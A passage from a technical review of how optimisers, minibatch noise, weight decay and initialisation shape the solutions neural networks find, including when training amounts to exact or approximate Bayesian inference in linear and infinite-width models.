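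The general theorem has several conditions:

- The loss must have continuous third derivatives.
- The minima must form a smooth set on which the Hessian has the same number of nonzero eigenvalues everywhere.
- Gradient flow from any nearby point must converge to this set.
- The learning rate must go to zero while the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η².

An ordinary ReLU network violates the first condition because the ReLU function has a corner at zero. The theorem also assumes the limit of small steps, so it doesn't cover training at the edge of stability. It does allow other kinds of noise, including noise that pushes the weights along the set, but such noise can produce a random walk as well as a steady drift.

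Ordinary minibatch noise on a squared loss, by contrast, disappears at a perfect fit. The gradient for one example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. If every error is zero, every batch has a gradient of zero and the drift stops. Suppose the two-weight model has training examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), which it can fit exactly. A step on an example with input x changes D by the factor 1 − η²x⁴(ab − 1)². As ab approaches 1, this factor approaches 1 for both examples, so D stops changing under SGD, as it does under GD.

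Whether SGD keeps drifting therefore depends on the training task. Minibatch noise persists when labels contradict each other or when the loss stays above zero, as in most language-model training. The label-noise theorem doesn't automatically apply in those cases, because it requires both a set of minima and noise with a particular covariance.

### Training without random batches

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether random batches are essential for finding good solutions, or whether carefully tuned full-batch training can generalise as well. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With settings tuned for SGD, switching to full batches lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. They then changed the full-batch procedure in stages.

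| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes through the data | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate as well | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on groups of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

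Gradient clipping shortens steps when the gradient is too large, which limits the damage from sudden instabilities. Together with longer training, it closed most of the gap between GD and SGD, so much of GD's original disadvantage came from difficulty in optimising rather than a lack of noise. The gradient penalty has the form that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed groups of images, so it reproduced the average effect of minibatches without their randomness. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference.

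These runs still used random crops and reflections of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 per cent, compared with 95.20 per cent for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, compared with 84.32 per cent for SGD with its default settings and 90.07 per cent for SGD with retuned settings.

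Simply adding noise to full-batch training didn't reproduce the benefit of SGD. One kind of noise lowered the accuracy from 75.42 to 61.41 per cent, and another raised it only to 79.25 per cent. Even so, random batches weren't necessary for high accuracy in these experiments, although SGD needs much less computation. The two procedures may also find different solutions that are equally accurate.

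### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Large steps, small batches and label noise can all favour flatter solutions, but whether this improves predictions on new data is disputed. The intuitive argument for flatness is that new data shift the loss slightly, and a small shift should raise the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that Keskar and colleagues gave this idea experimental support in 2016, when they found that large-batch training led to sharper minima and worse test performance. Later comparisons of many small image classifiers also found a correlation between flatness and generalisation, though critics questioned whether averaging over so many settings hid cases where the correlation failed.

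Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling can change the sharpness of a network without changing its function. In the two-weight model, for example, the sharpness rises from 2 at t = 0 to about 55 at t = 2, while the predictions stay the same. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

One reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness does this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. If a changes by a small fraction p and b by a small fraction q, the loss at any point on the hyperbola becomes about ½(p + q)². This doesn't depend on t, so all the solutions are equally sharp by this measure. Another possible reply is that training rarely reaches the extreme rescalings in Dinh and colleagues' argument, so ordinary sharpness could still be informative about the networks that training finds.

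Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent models. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative, so sharper models sometimes had lower error. In several experiments, sharper models also did better on data unlike the training set. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to test error, and whether a higher learning rate helped depended on the task. A correlation between flatness and accuracy in one set of experiments may therefore come from a setting, such as the learning rate, that affects both.

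Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks flat minima directly by training the network to have a low loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. It often improves test accuracy, which is also evidence that flatness helps, though the improvement could come from some other effect of SAM on the solution.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained one group of networks on 60 handwritten digits and another on 60,000, then measured the flatness of both groups using only the loss on the 60 digits. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go in each direction before the loss exceeded 0.1. The networks trained on 60 digits were flatter by this measure but reached only about 67 per cent test accuracy, compared with about 98 per cent for those trained on 60,000.

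The result is a counterexample to the claim that the flattest solution for a given training set generalises best, but it doesn't show that sharpness is generally useful. When Fan and colleagues instead added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the networks were also sharper on the original loss but generalised badly. When they kept the dataset fixed and varied the training method, SAM and small batches found flatter solutions, which tended to generalise better.

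Both outcomes are possible in the regression with input (1, 2). Label noise moves training towards (2, 0) rather than (0, 1), because (2, 0) has half the sharpness. This flatter solution predicts every new input correctly if the true relationship is w = (2, 0), but the sharper one does if it is w = (0, 1). The training example is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the loss or its curvature which solution is right.

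## How optimiser choice, weight decay and batch size affect dependence on initialisation

GD, SGD and gradient flow all move the weights along the gradient or an estimate of it. Many other optimisers rescale the gradient first, which changes the direction of each step. So two optimisers can start from the same weights, fit the same data and end at different solutions, even if both take infinitely small steps without noise.

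### Steps that use only the sign

Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent slopes, and v, the average of their squares. Each step changes the weight by −ηm/√v. If the slope is steady, m/√v is either 1 or −1, so the weight moves by η however steep the loss is. A simple stand-in for Adam therefore uses only the sign of each slope. In the two-weight model this gives

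a → a − η sign(rb), b → b − η sign(ra).

While a and b are both positive, both slopes have the same sign as r, so the two weights move up or down together by the same amount. This keeps a − b fixed, whereas gradient flow would keep a² − b² fixed.

From (2, 0.1), where a − b is 1.9, the sign-based run ends at about (2.33, 0.43), while gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The sign-based run raises D from 3.99 to about 5.24, and its solution has a sharpness of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for gradient flow. From (2, 1), the sign-based run lowers D from 3 to about 2.24 and ends at about (1.62, 0.62), which is flatter than the gradient-flow solution. Since D = (a − b)(a + b) and sign-based steps keep a − b fixed, D rises when the weights have to grow to fit the data and falls when they have to shrink.

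Sign-based steps also change how the solution distribution depends on the initialisation scale. Since a − b equals 2 sinh(t) on the positive branch, the endpoint is t = arcsinh((a − b)/2). If the starting weights have opposite signs, |a| − |b| replaces a − b in this formula. For independent Gaussian starting weights with standard deviation s, half of all runs end within the following distances of t = 0.

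| s | Gradient flow | Small sign-based steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Sign-based steps reduce the spread for large starting weights but increase it for small ones, so they don't simply erase the effect of initialisation.

Some optimisers fall between these two extremes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, replace √v in Adam's formula with v to the power p. Setting p = 0 does not rescale the slopes, and p = ½ gives Adam. Without the averaging, small steps in the two-weight model keep a^(2−2p) − b^(2−2p) fixed while both weights are positive. Training from (2, 0.1) with p = ¼ ends at about (2.13, 0.47), between the endpoints for p = 0 and p = ½.

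Das and colleagues prove a more general result. If an optimiser scales the slopes of a and b by different factors, a single step generally changes D by an amount proportional to η. For GD, by the one-step formula, the change is only proportional to η². Their result doesn't give the direction of the change.

They also ran several optimisers on the two-weight model from the start (1, 6), where D = −35. Full-batch Adam stopped at D ≈ −27, close to the −26.9 predicted by the sign-based rule. When the target cycled through 0, 1 and 2 to imitate minibatches, both SGD and Adam reached D ≈ 0. The sign-based rule can't explain Adam's result, because a change of target flips the signs of both slopes together and leaves a − b unchanged. But Adam's averages cover many steps during which a and b are moving, so its steps in the two weights aren't exactly equal.

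### How fast weight decay acts

Weight decay reduces the continuum in the two-weight model to two balanced minima, but the weights take time to reach them. With the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), gradient flow follows

da/dτ = −rb − λa, db/dτ = −ra − λb.

The terms containing r cancel in the rate of change of D = a² − b², as they do without the penalty, leaving dD/dτ = −2λD. After training time τ, D has therefore shrunk to exp(−2λτ) times its starting value. Das and colleagues prove the same formula for the corresponding matrices in linear networks of any depth.

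Training may stop long before D gets close to zero. With λ = 0.001, D takes about 347 units of time to halve, or about 3,470 steps with η = 0.1. Near the hyperbola, however, the error of a run from (2, 0.1) falls by a factor of 100 in about one unit of time, or ten steps. If training stops when the loss levels off, the weights will still be close to (2.06, 0.49), even though this point is no longer a minimum.

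The effect also depends on the optimiser. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the penalty to the loss. With this kind of decay and sign-based steps, a − b shrinks as exp(−λτ) while both weights are positive.

### The effect of initialisation scale in ResNets

The 9-layer ResNets whose test accuracy depended so strongly on the initialisation scale come from a larger experiment. Das and colleagues trained 6,250 networks of this design on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of

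- 25 initialisation scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard scale,
- five optimisers: SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon,
- five batch sizes, from 16 to 256,
- ten random seeds.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the next one. Muon makes the update to each weight matrix approximately orthogonal, so that it has a similar size in every direction. Every run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually decayed.

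From each run, they kept the weights with the lowest validation loss and measured the test accuracy. They then averaged the accuracy over the seeds and took the difference in this average between the best and worst initialisation scales. They call this difference initialisation memory, and it is the spread given in the results below.

At batch size 128, SGD had a spread of 26.5 percentage points, even though it fitted the training data almost perfectly at every initial scale. The spread was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay can't explain why it depended so little on the initial scale. Adam, AdamW and Muon also brought the weights towards a common size, but SGD did not.

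A small spread doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy. At batch size 16, Adam's spread was only 1.6 points, but its accuracy was about 82 to 84 per cent, while SGD reached 88.1 per cent from the smallest starting weights. The comparison at this batch size is also harder to interpret, because Adam's validation loss was lowest after about six epochs, before the network had fully fitted the training data.

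Momentum reduced SGD's spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but hardly changed it at 128. A likely reason is that momentum makes the steps larger. At the usual setting of 0.9, it raises the effective learning rate to about ten times the nominal one. SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum had similar spreads, 9.7 points at batch size 16 and 23.8 at 128.

Training for much longer at the low learning rate made almost no difference. After 5,000 epochs, SGD's spread was 21.9 points at batch size 16 and about 26 at 128. This control used only one seed and five scales.

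By contrast, a standard SGD recipe removed the spread at batch size 128. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, it reached 94.2 per cent accuracy from both the smallest and the largest starting weights. Das and colleagues tested only these two scales, so an intermediate scale could give a different result. Still, the contrast with the low-learning-rate runs shows that dependence on initialisation comes from the whole recipe rather than from SGD alone.

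### Three clocks

To explain these results, Das and colleagues propose three running totals, which they call clocks. Each measures how strongly one mechanism has acted over all the steps so far:

- Σ η²/b for minibatch noise in SGD, which changes D by an amount proportional to η²/b per step, where b is the batch size.
- λ Σ η for weight decay, which shrinks D by a fraction of about 2λη per step.
- Σ η for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which can change D by an amount proportional to η per step.

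The table compares the first two clocks with the spreads for SGD without momentum. The clock values don't account for learning rate decay within each run.

| Learning rate | λ | Batch size | Epochs | Σ η²/b | λ Σ η | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | 0 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 16 | 300 | 0.047 | 0 | 22.8 |
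| 0.01 | 0 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 0 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 0 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 0.047 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

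Without weight decay, the spread stays above 20 points while the first clock is below 1, and falls below 10 points once the clock reaches about 5. This explains why the 5,000-epoch runs changed so little. Training nearly 17 times as long multiplies the clock by only about 17, while raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100.

The weight-decay clock also fits fairly well. Two settings where it equals 0.94 have similar spreads, although their learning rates differ tenfold. But two settings where it equals 7.5 have spreads of 2.8 and 0.4. The second also has a much higher noise clock, so a single clock doesn't determine the result when several mechanisms act together. Many rows come from a single seed, so small differences are hard to interpret.

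For Adam, the summed learning rate Σ η is about 750 at batch size 16, 94 at 128 and 47 at 256. The corresponding spreads are 1.6, 4.3 and 5.3 points, so the spread increases as Σ η falls.

With a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, which halves all three clocks. It also halves the noise term in each step, which halves the SGD clock again, to a quarter of its original value.

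Das and colleagues also tested the clocks during training. At each epoch, they estimated how steeply validation accuracy changed with initialisation scale, then plotted this slope against the relevant clock instead of the epoch. The curves for the five batch sizes approximately lined up. This is reasonable evidence for the clocks under Adam, where the slope fell substantially during training. The evidence is weaker for plain SGD because the slope hardly changed, and flat curves would line up under almost any rescaling of time.

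### Batch normalisation and other limits

The timescales come from calculations for linear networks, whereas the ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance within the batch. Multiplying all the weights feeding into such a layer by a positive constant barely changes the network's function, because the normalisation cancels the scaling.

This gives the initialisation scale a different role than in the two-weight model. Multiplying the weights by c divides their gradient by c, so an SGD step is c² times smaller relative to the weights. The largest scale in the experiment is 25 times the smallest, so SGD's first relative steps are about 625 times smaller at the largest scale. Adam's steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so its first relative steps are only about 25 times smaller. Part of the difference between SGD and Adam may therefore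 come from how much the weights can change direction during training.

Normalisation also helps to explain why weight decay is so effective. Scaling normalised weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Gradient flow therefore keeps their length constant, and a finite step of SGD can only increase it. Without weight decay, SGD can't shrink weights that start large.

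When Das and colleagues added randomly altered images, the spread at batch size 128 was still 18.9 points with batch normalisation and 15.2 with layer normalisation, which works on one example at a time. In deeper ResNets, large starting weights often prevented SGD from fitting the training data, so the spread in those networks reflects failed training as well as differences between equally good fits.

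These experiments all used CIFAR-10 and varied only the overall scale of the starting weights, so they don't show how large the effect is in language models or whether other features of the initialisation matter. A spread of zero means that changing the scale doesn't change the average accuracy, but two runs with different seeds can still compute different functions. The tuned recipe may have removed only one of the ways the solution depends on its starting point.

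### Adam's memory and minibatch noise

For Adam, the effect of batch size also depends on how far back the running averages m and v reach, which β₁ and β₂ control respectively. An average with setting β reaches back about 1/(1 − β) steps, so the common defaults of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 give about 10 and 1,000 steps.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, approximate Adam by a rule without memory plus a correction. For full batches, the correction is the term already mentioned that involves the sum of the absolute slopes. It acts like a penalty with a strength proportional to

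β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

The sum of the absolute slopes measures how much the loss can rise if every weight moves by a small fixed amount, so a positive strength favours flatter regions. But with the default settings the expression is negative, 9 − 999 = −990, which favours steeper regions. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, a common choice for large language models, gives −10, and setting β₁ = β₂ gives zero.

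Minibatch noise adds terms that counteract this preference for steep regions. These terms are proportional to the noise scale divided by the batch size. The noise scale is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Cattaneo and Shigida predict that, with β₁ = 0.9, the effect of β₂ reverses when the batch size is about twice the noise scale. Raising β₂ should favour flatter regions when the batch size is much smaller than that threshold and steeper regions when it is much larger.

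Cattaneo and Shigida tested the prediction on a small transformer, trained on Wikipedia text until it overfitted. Larger values of β₂ mostly improved its best validation score with small batches and worsened it with large ones. In a 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens, the effect of β₂ on sharpness reversed in the same way. Because the theory omits several terms and assumes fairly small noise, they use it to predict the direction of the effect but not the best settings.

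### Solutions from different optimisers

Optimisers can also differ in the features they learn. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss, so that an optimiser wouldn't look different just because it trained faster. This removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but the power p still affected how the updates were distributed across the weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones. It also changed which images were hardest.

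Adam rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo on three handwritten-digit tasks in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Even from the same starting weights, Shampoo produced hidden-unit activity that occupied fewer dimensions. Networks trained with Shampoo also had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks at the end, because they lost less accuracy on the earlier ones.

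Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD and AdamW overshoot because they ignore how changing one weight affects the gradients of the others, and that the later corrections leave residual changes in dimensions the task doesn't need. Learning a new task would then disturb more of what the network has already learned. They present the experiments as illustrations of this idea, and the networks are too small to establish how general it is.

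*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. Yu and Morozov trained four small networks on handwritten digits, each from 75 random starts per optimiser, and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They then searched for low-loss curved paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each optimiser.

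For three of the four networks, the peak loss on these paths was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The L-BFGS weights were also more spread out. L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss, but in the three classifiers it overfitted unless training stopped early. With early stopping, its test loss was similar to SGD's, and the difference in peak loss remained.

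In this comparison, L-BFGS used the whole training set at every step, while SGD used batches of 64. Either the curvature estimates or the absence of minibatch noise could therefore have led L-BFGS to more isolated solutions.

*Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of learned functions. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to predict how much large US companies' share prices would vary the next day. Many combinations had nearly the same test error. To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the random seed, they gave all three optimisers the same starting weights and data order.

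In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser altered the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the training with either optimiser. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on a transformer. Across the comparisons, the predictions differed by 5.0 to 16.7 per cent of the typical forecasting error, while the size of the errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser, so these settings may account for part of the difference.

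The different predictions also led to different decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose shares for simulated portfolios, over a period that included the training data. The portfolios from two networks of the same kind had almost the same return relative to risk before trading costs, but 16.3 per cent of one portfolio was replaced each day, compared with 10.5 per cent of the other.

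## Cases where training is Bayesian inference, exactly or nearly

A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the data. The solution distribution also depends on the optimiser, so two optimisers that produce different distributions from the same random starts can't both sample from the same posterior. In some models, however, gradient flow samples exactly from the posterior whose prior is the distribution of starting weights.

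### Linear regression

Gradient flow in an overparameterised linear regression ends at the zero-loss point closest to the starting weights. Suppose that the targets contain no noise and that we draw each starting weight independently from its prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s².

We can split any weight vector w into a part u in the span of the training inputs and a part v perpendicular to all of them. The equations Xw = y involve only u, and they fix it at X⁺y. Since u and v are independent under this prior, the posterior leaves v with its prior distribution. From each random start, gradient flow also moves u to X⁺y and never changes v, so each endpoint is an exact, independent sample from the posterior.

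Matthews, Hron and colleagues called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" in a 2017 paper for the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. It gives the same distribution as drawing weights from the prior and keeping only those that fit, a method that would not work in practice because almost no draw fits a real-valued target exactly.

The match depends on the shape of the prior. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 2, suppose the starting weights are still independent but have variances 1 and 4. Gradient flow still moves each starting point to the nearest point on the zero-loss line, so the endpoints have mean (0.4, 0.8) and a variance of 1.6 along the line. The posterior has mean (0.12, 0.94) and a variance of about 1.18. The two distributions differ because u and v are now correlated, so the data also provide information about v, which gradient flow does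 not use. Making each weight's learning rate proportional to its prior variance restores the exact match.

### Noisy targets

If the targets contain Gaussian noise, a posterior sample shouldn't fit them perfectly. We can still turn each posterior sample into an optimisation problem, but with two changes. Each run adds fresh noise ε to the targets, with the same variance σ² as the noise in the data, and it minimises

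|y + ε − Xw|²/σ² + |w − w₀|²/s².

The second term pulls the weights towards their own random initial values w₀. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives this objective from the formula for the posterior.

A model with a single weight shows why both changes matter. Let the input and target be 1, and let the prior and the noise have variance 1. The posterior then has mean ½ and variance ½. Plain gradient flow ends at w = 1 in every run. The objective above has its minimum at (1 + ε + w₀)/2, which has the correct mean and variance. Leaving out either ε or w₀ would halve the variance.

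The result is exact only for linear models. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* says that variants for neural networks may be very crude approximations. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) instead applies sample-based inference to a linear approximation of the network.

When training produces posterior samples, it can also help compare models. A standard Bayesian score is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the whole dataset before seeing it. This equals the product of the probabilities of each example given the earlier ones. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear model on the first example, then the first two, and so on, each time recording the loss on the next example. The sum of these losses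 gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. A model that needs few examples to predict the rest has small losses and a high bound. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that a similar mechanism links training speed to generalisation in deep networks, although SGD has no exact posterior interpretation there.

### The closest zero-loss distribution

Instead of training many separate sets of weights, we can train the parameters of a distribution over weights. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, do this with a Gaussian that has mean μ and covariance SSᵀ. They minimise the expected loss of a random draw, which for a linear model is proportional to

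|y − Xμ|² + tr(XSSᵀXᵀ).

The first term is zero when the mean fits the data, and the second is zero when all draws make the same predictions at the training inputs. Many distributions satisfy both conditions, including one concentrated at a single point and a Gaussian spread along the zero-loss set.

Wenger and colleagues prove that if training reaches the minimum, it selects the zero-loss distribution closest to the starting one in 2-Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance, we pair draws from the two distributions to minimise the average squared distance within pairs, then take the square root of that average. The theorem holds for GD and SGD, with or without momentum.

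As with a single set of weights, every update to μ or to a column of S is a combination of training inputs, so nothing changes in the directions perpendicular to those inputs. The final distribution is the same as if we had moved every starting draw to its nearest zero-loss point. It is also the distribution of an ensemble of linear models trained separately from random starts.

This distribution equals the Bayesian posterior if the starting variances are equal, but not if they are 1 and 4, as in the regression above. Bayes' rule changes the relative probabilities of weight settings without moving any draws, so the posterior probability of a zero-loss point depends on how likely that point was under the prior, not on how many starting points lie closest to it.

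An approximate posterior is usually trained to minimise the expected loss plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. This divergence becomes infinite when the width of a Gaussian posterior shrinks to zero in some direction, as it must to fit noiseless data perfectly. The 2-Wasserstein distance stays finite because it measures how far the probability mass has moved.

Wenger and colleagues also prove a version for two-class linear classifiers with an exponential loss. It requires that some weights classify every example correctly, and that the examples nearest the boundary span all the training inputs. After rescaling, the mean approaches the maximum-margin solution within the span of the inputs, and the variance within that span falls to zero. In directions perpendicular to the span, the mean and variance stay at their initial values. Wenger and colleagues expect the implicit bias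 to be more complex for deep networks. Even for linear models, they leave open what happens when the covariance is parameterised by something other than S.

### Two kernels for infinitely wide networks

Some neural networks become linear in their weights as their width goes to infinity, so we can calculate the distribution of trained functions exactly. The calculation uses two kernels, functions that assign a number to every pair of inputs.

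The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel κ(x, x′) is the covariance between the network's outputs at x and x′ over random initialisations. Each output is a sum of contributions from many random hidden units, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. This makes the random function a Gaussian process.

The NTK, written Θ(x, x′), determines how much correcting the network's output at one input changes its output at the other. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

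For a set X of training inputs with targets y, let A = Θ(x′, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹. If f₀ is the function that the network computes before training, gradient flow on squared error ends at

f(x′) = f₀(x′) + A(y − f₀(X)).

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a minus sign before the correction. This must be a misprint, because with a minus sign the formula would give 2f₀ − y at a training input instead of y.

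Since f₀ is Gaussian with covariance κ, the trained output is Gaussian too. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive its mean and variance:

mean = Ay, variance = κ(x′, x′) − 2Aκ(X, x′) + Aκ(X, X)Aᵀ.

With the random network as the prior, the Bayesian posterior has a similar form, with B = κ(x′, X)κ(X, X)⁻¹ in place of A. Its mean is By, and its variance simplifies to κ(x′, x′) − Bκ(X, x′).

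With one training input x and one test input x′, all these matrices become single numbers. Let the random network's output have variance 1 at both inputs, and let κ be the covariance between the two outputs. The matrix A becomes the ratio ρ = Θ(x′, x)/Θ(x, x). The trained output at x′ has variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρκ and the posterior has variance 1 − κ², so the difference is (ρ − κ)².

Suppose κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8. The trained networks' test predictions then have mean 0.8y and variance 0.84, while the posterior has mean 0.5y and variance 0.75. The single data point therefore influences the test prediction more after training than it does in the posterior under this prior, but the trained networks' predictions also vary more.

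When training has removed a fraction c of the network's initial error at x, the formulas hold with cρ in place of ρ. The variance at x′ therefore starts at 1, falls to 0.75 when c = 0.625, and rises to 0.84 by the end of training. When the variance is lowest, the distribution at x′ is exactly the Bayesian one, with mean 0.5y. But the network hasn't yet fully fitted the training example, and the distributions at other test inputs would generally match their Bayesian counterparts at other times or not at all.

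### Why training every layer gives no posterior

Lee and colleagues state that in general the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. The example shows the difficulty for Gaussian process priors with mean zero. Suppose that Θ(x, x) = 3 at every input, so Θ(x, x′) = 2.4. The prior's kernel must be a multiple of Θ to give the correct means whichever input we train on, and the multiple must be 0.78 to give the variance of 0.84 at x′. But at another test input with κ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, the trained variance is 1.12, and the multiple would have to be 0.58. We could construct a prior that works for one particular set of training inputs, but it would have to change whenever the inputs changed.

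*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains the mismatch. The NTK, Θ, is a sum of contributions from all the layers. The last layer contributes exactly κ, and the earlier layers contribute the remainder, Θ − κ. In the linear approximation, the last layer's coefficients start at random values, as sample-then-optimise requires. The earlier layers' coefficients measure changes from the initial weights, so they all start at zero. Training adjusts them to fit the data, but they add no variance to the initial function.

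If we freeze the earlier layers and train only the last, the model is a linear regression on random features. Then Θ = κ and A = B, so every trained network is an exact sample from the NNGP posterior, but the hidden layers learn nothing. Lee and colleagues note that training every layer may also give a posterior if the activation is linear and there are no biases, because Θ is then a multiple of κ and the factor cancels in A.

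### Adding the missing variance

He et al. correct the mismatch by adding a random function δ to the network and keeping it fixed during training. To construct δ, they draw a second, independent set of initial weights, set its last-layer weights to zero, and take the dot product of the result with the network's initial output gradient at each input. Adding δ has the same effect as starting the earlier layers' coefficients at random values instead of zero. Since δ has covariance Θ − κ, the initial function now has covariance Θ, and the trained networks are exact samples from a posterior with Θ as the prior's kernel.

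In the example with Θ(x, x) = 3, the four procedures give the following distributions at x′.

| Procedure | Mean | Variance | Kernel of the matching prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1 | κ, before any data |
| Train the last layer only | 0.5y | 0.75 | κ |
| Train every layer | 0.8y | 0.84 | none |
| Train every layer with δ added | 0.8y | 1.08 | Θ |

The added function raises the variance after training but leaves the mean unchanged. He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, an ensemble of such networks always makes more cautious predictions than an ordinary deep ensemble. They also report better results on some data unlike the training set. But the correction changes the prior to suit the training procedure. It raises the variance of the outputs before training from 1 to 3, and they don't show that this better describes what we believed before seeing the data.

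For noisy data, He and colleagues also add noise to the targets and a penalty on the weights, as in the linear case. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, study the penalty (β/2)|w − w₀|² on its own. They prove that a wide network still behaves like a linear model under this penalty, which earlier work had assumed. The existing proofs didn't apply because they relied on the training error going to zero, which the penalty prevents. The penalty replaces Θ(X, X) with Θ(X, X) + βI in the formula for A, as noise of variance β would in a posterior mean. With β = 1, the mean in the example falls from 0.8y to 0.6y. The variance over random starts still isn't a posterior variance, because the penalty doesn't add the missing randomness.

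Zanger and colleagues obtain posterior samples without training an ensemble. They start from random network distillation, which detects unfamiliar inputs by training one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed random network on the training inputs. The two networks then agree on those inputs but usually differ elsewhere. In the infinite-width limit, half their expected squared difference equals the variance of a deep ensemble. In the example, the initial difference between the networks has variance 2 at each input instead of 1. Training reduces this variance at x′ to 1.68, twice the ensemble variance of 0.84.

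They then replace the fixed network with a function built in the same way as δ. The initial difference now has covariance Θ, and the difference left after training is a posterior sample minus the posterior mean. Adding an estimate of the mean gives a full posterior sample. One network with many outputs can provide many independent samples, because its outputs become independent in the infinite-width limit. A single extra network can provide the mean, since Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show how to shift a network's output so that training leads to the posterior mean from any random initialisation.

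Even a method designed to approximate the posterior can be farther from it than ordinary training. Mean-field variational inference, for example, fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) describes a proof by Coker and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the method's mean prediction goes to zero as the network gets wider, whatever the data.

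### What the infinite-width limit leaves out

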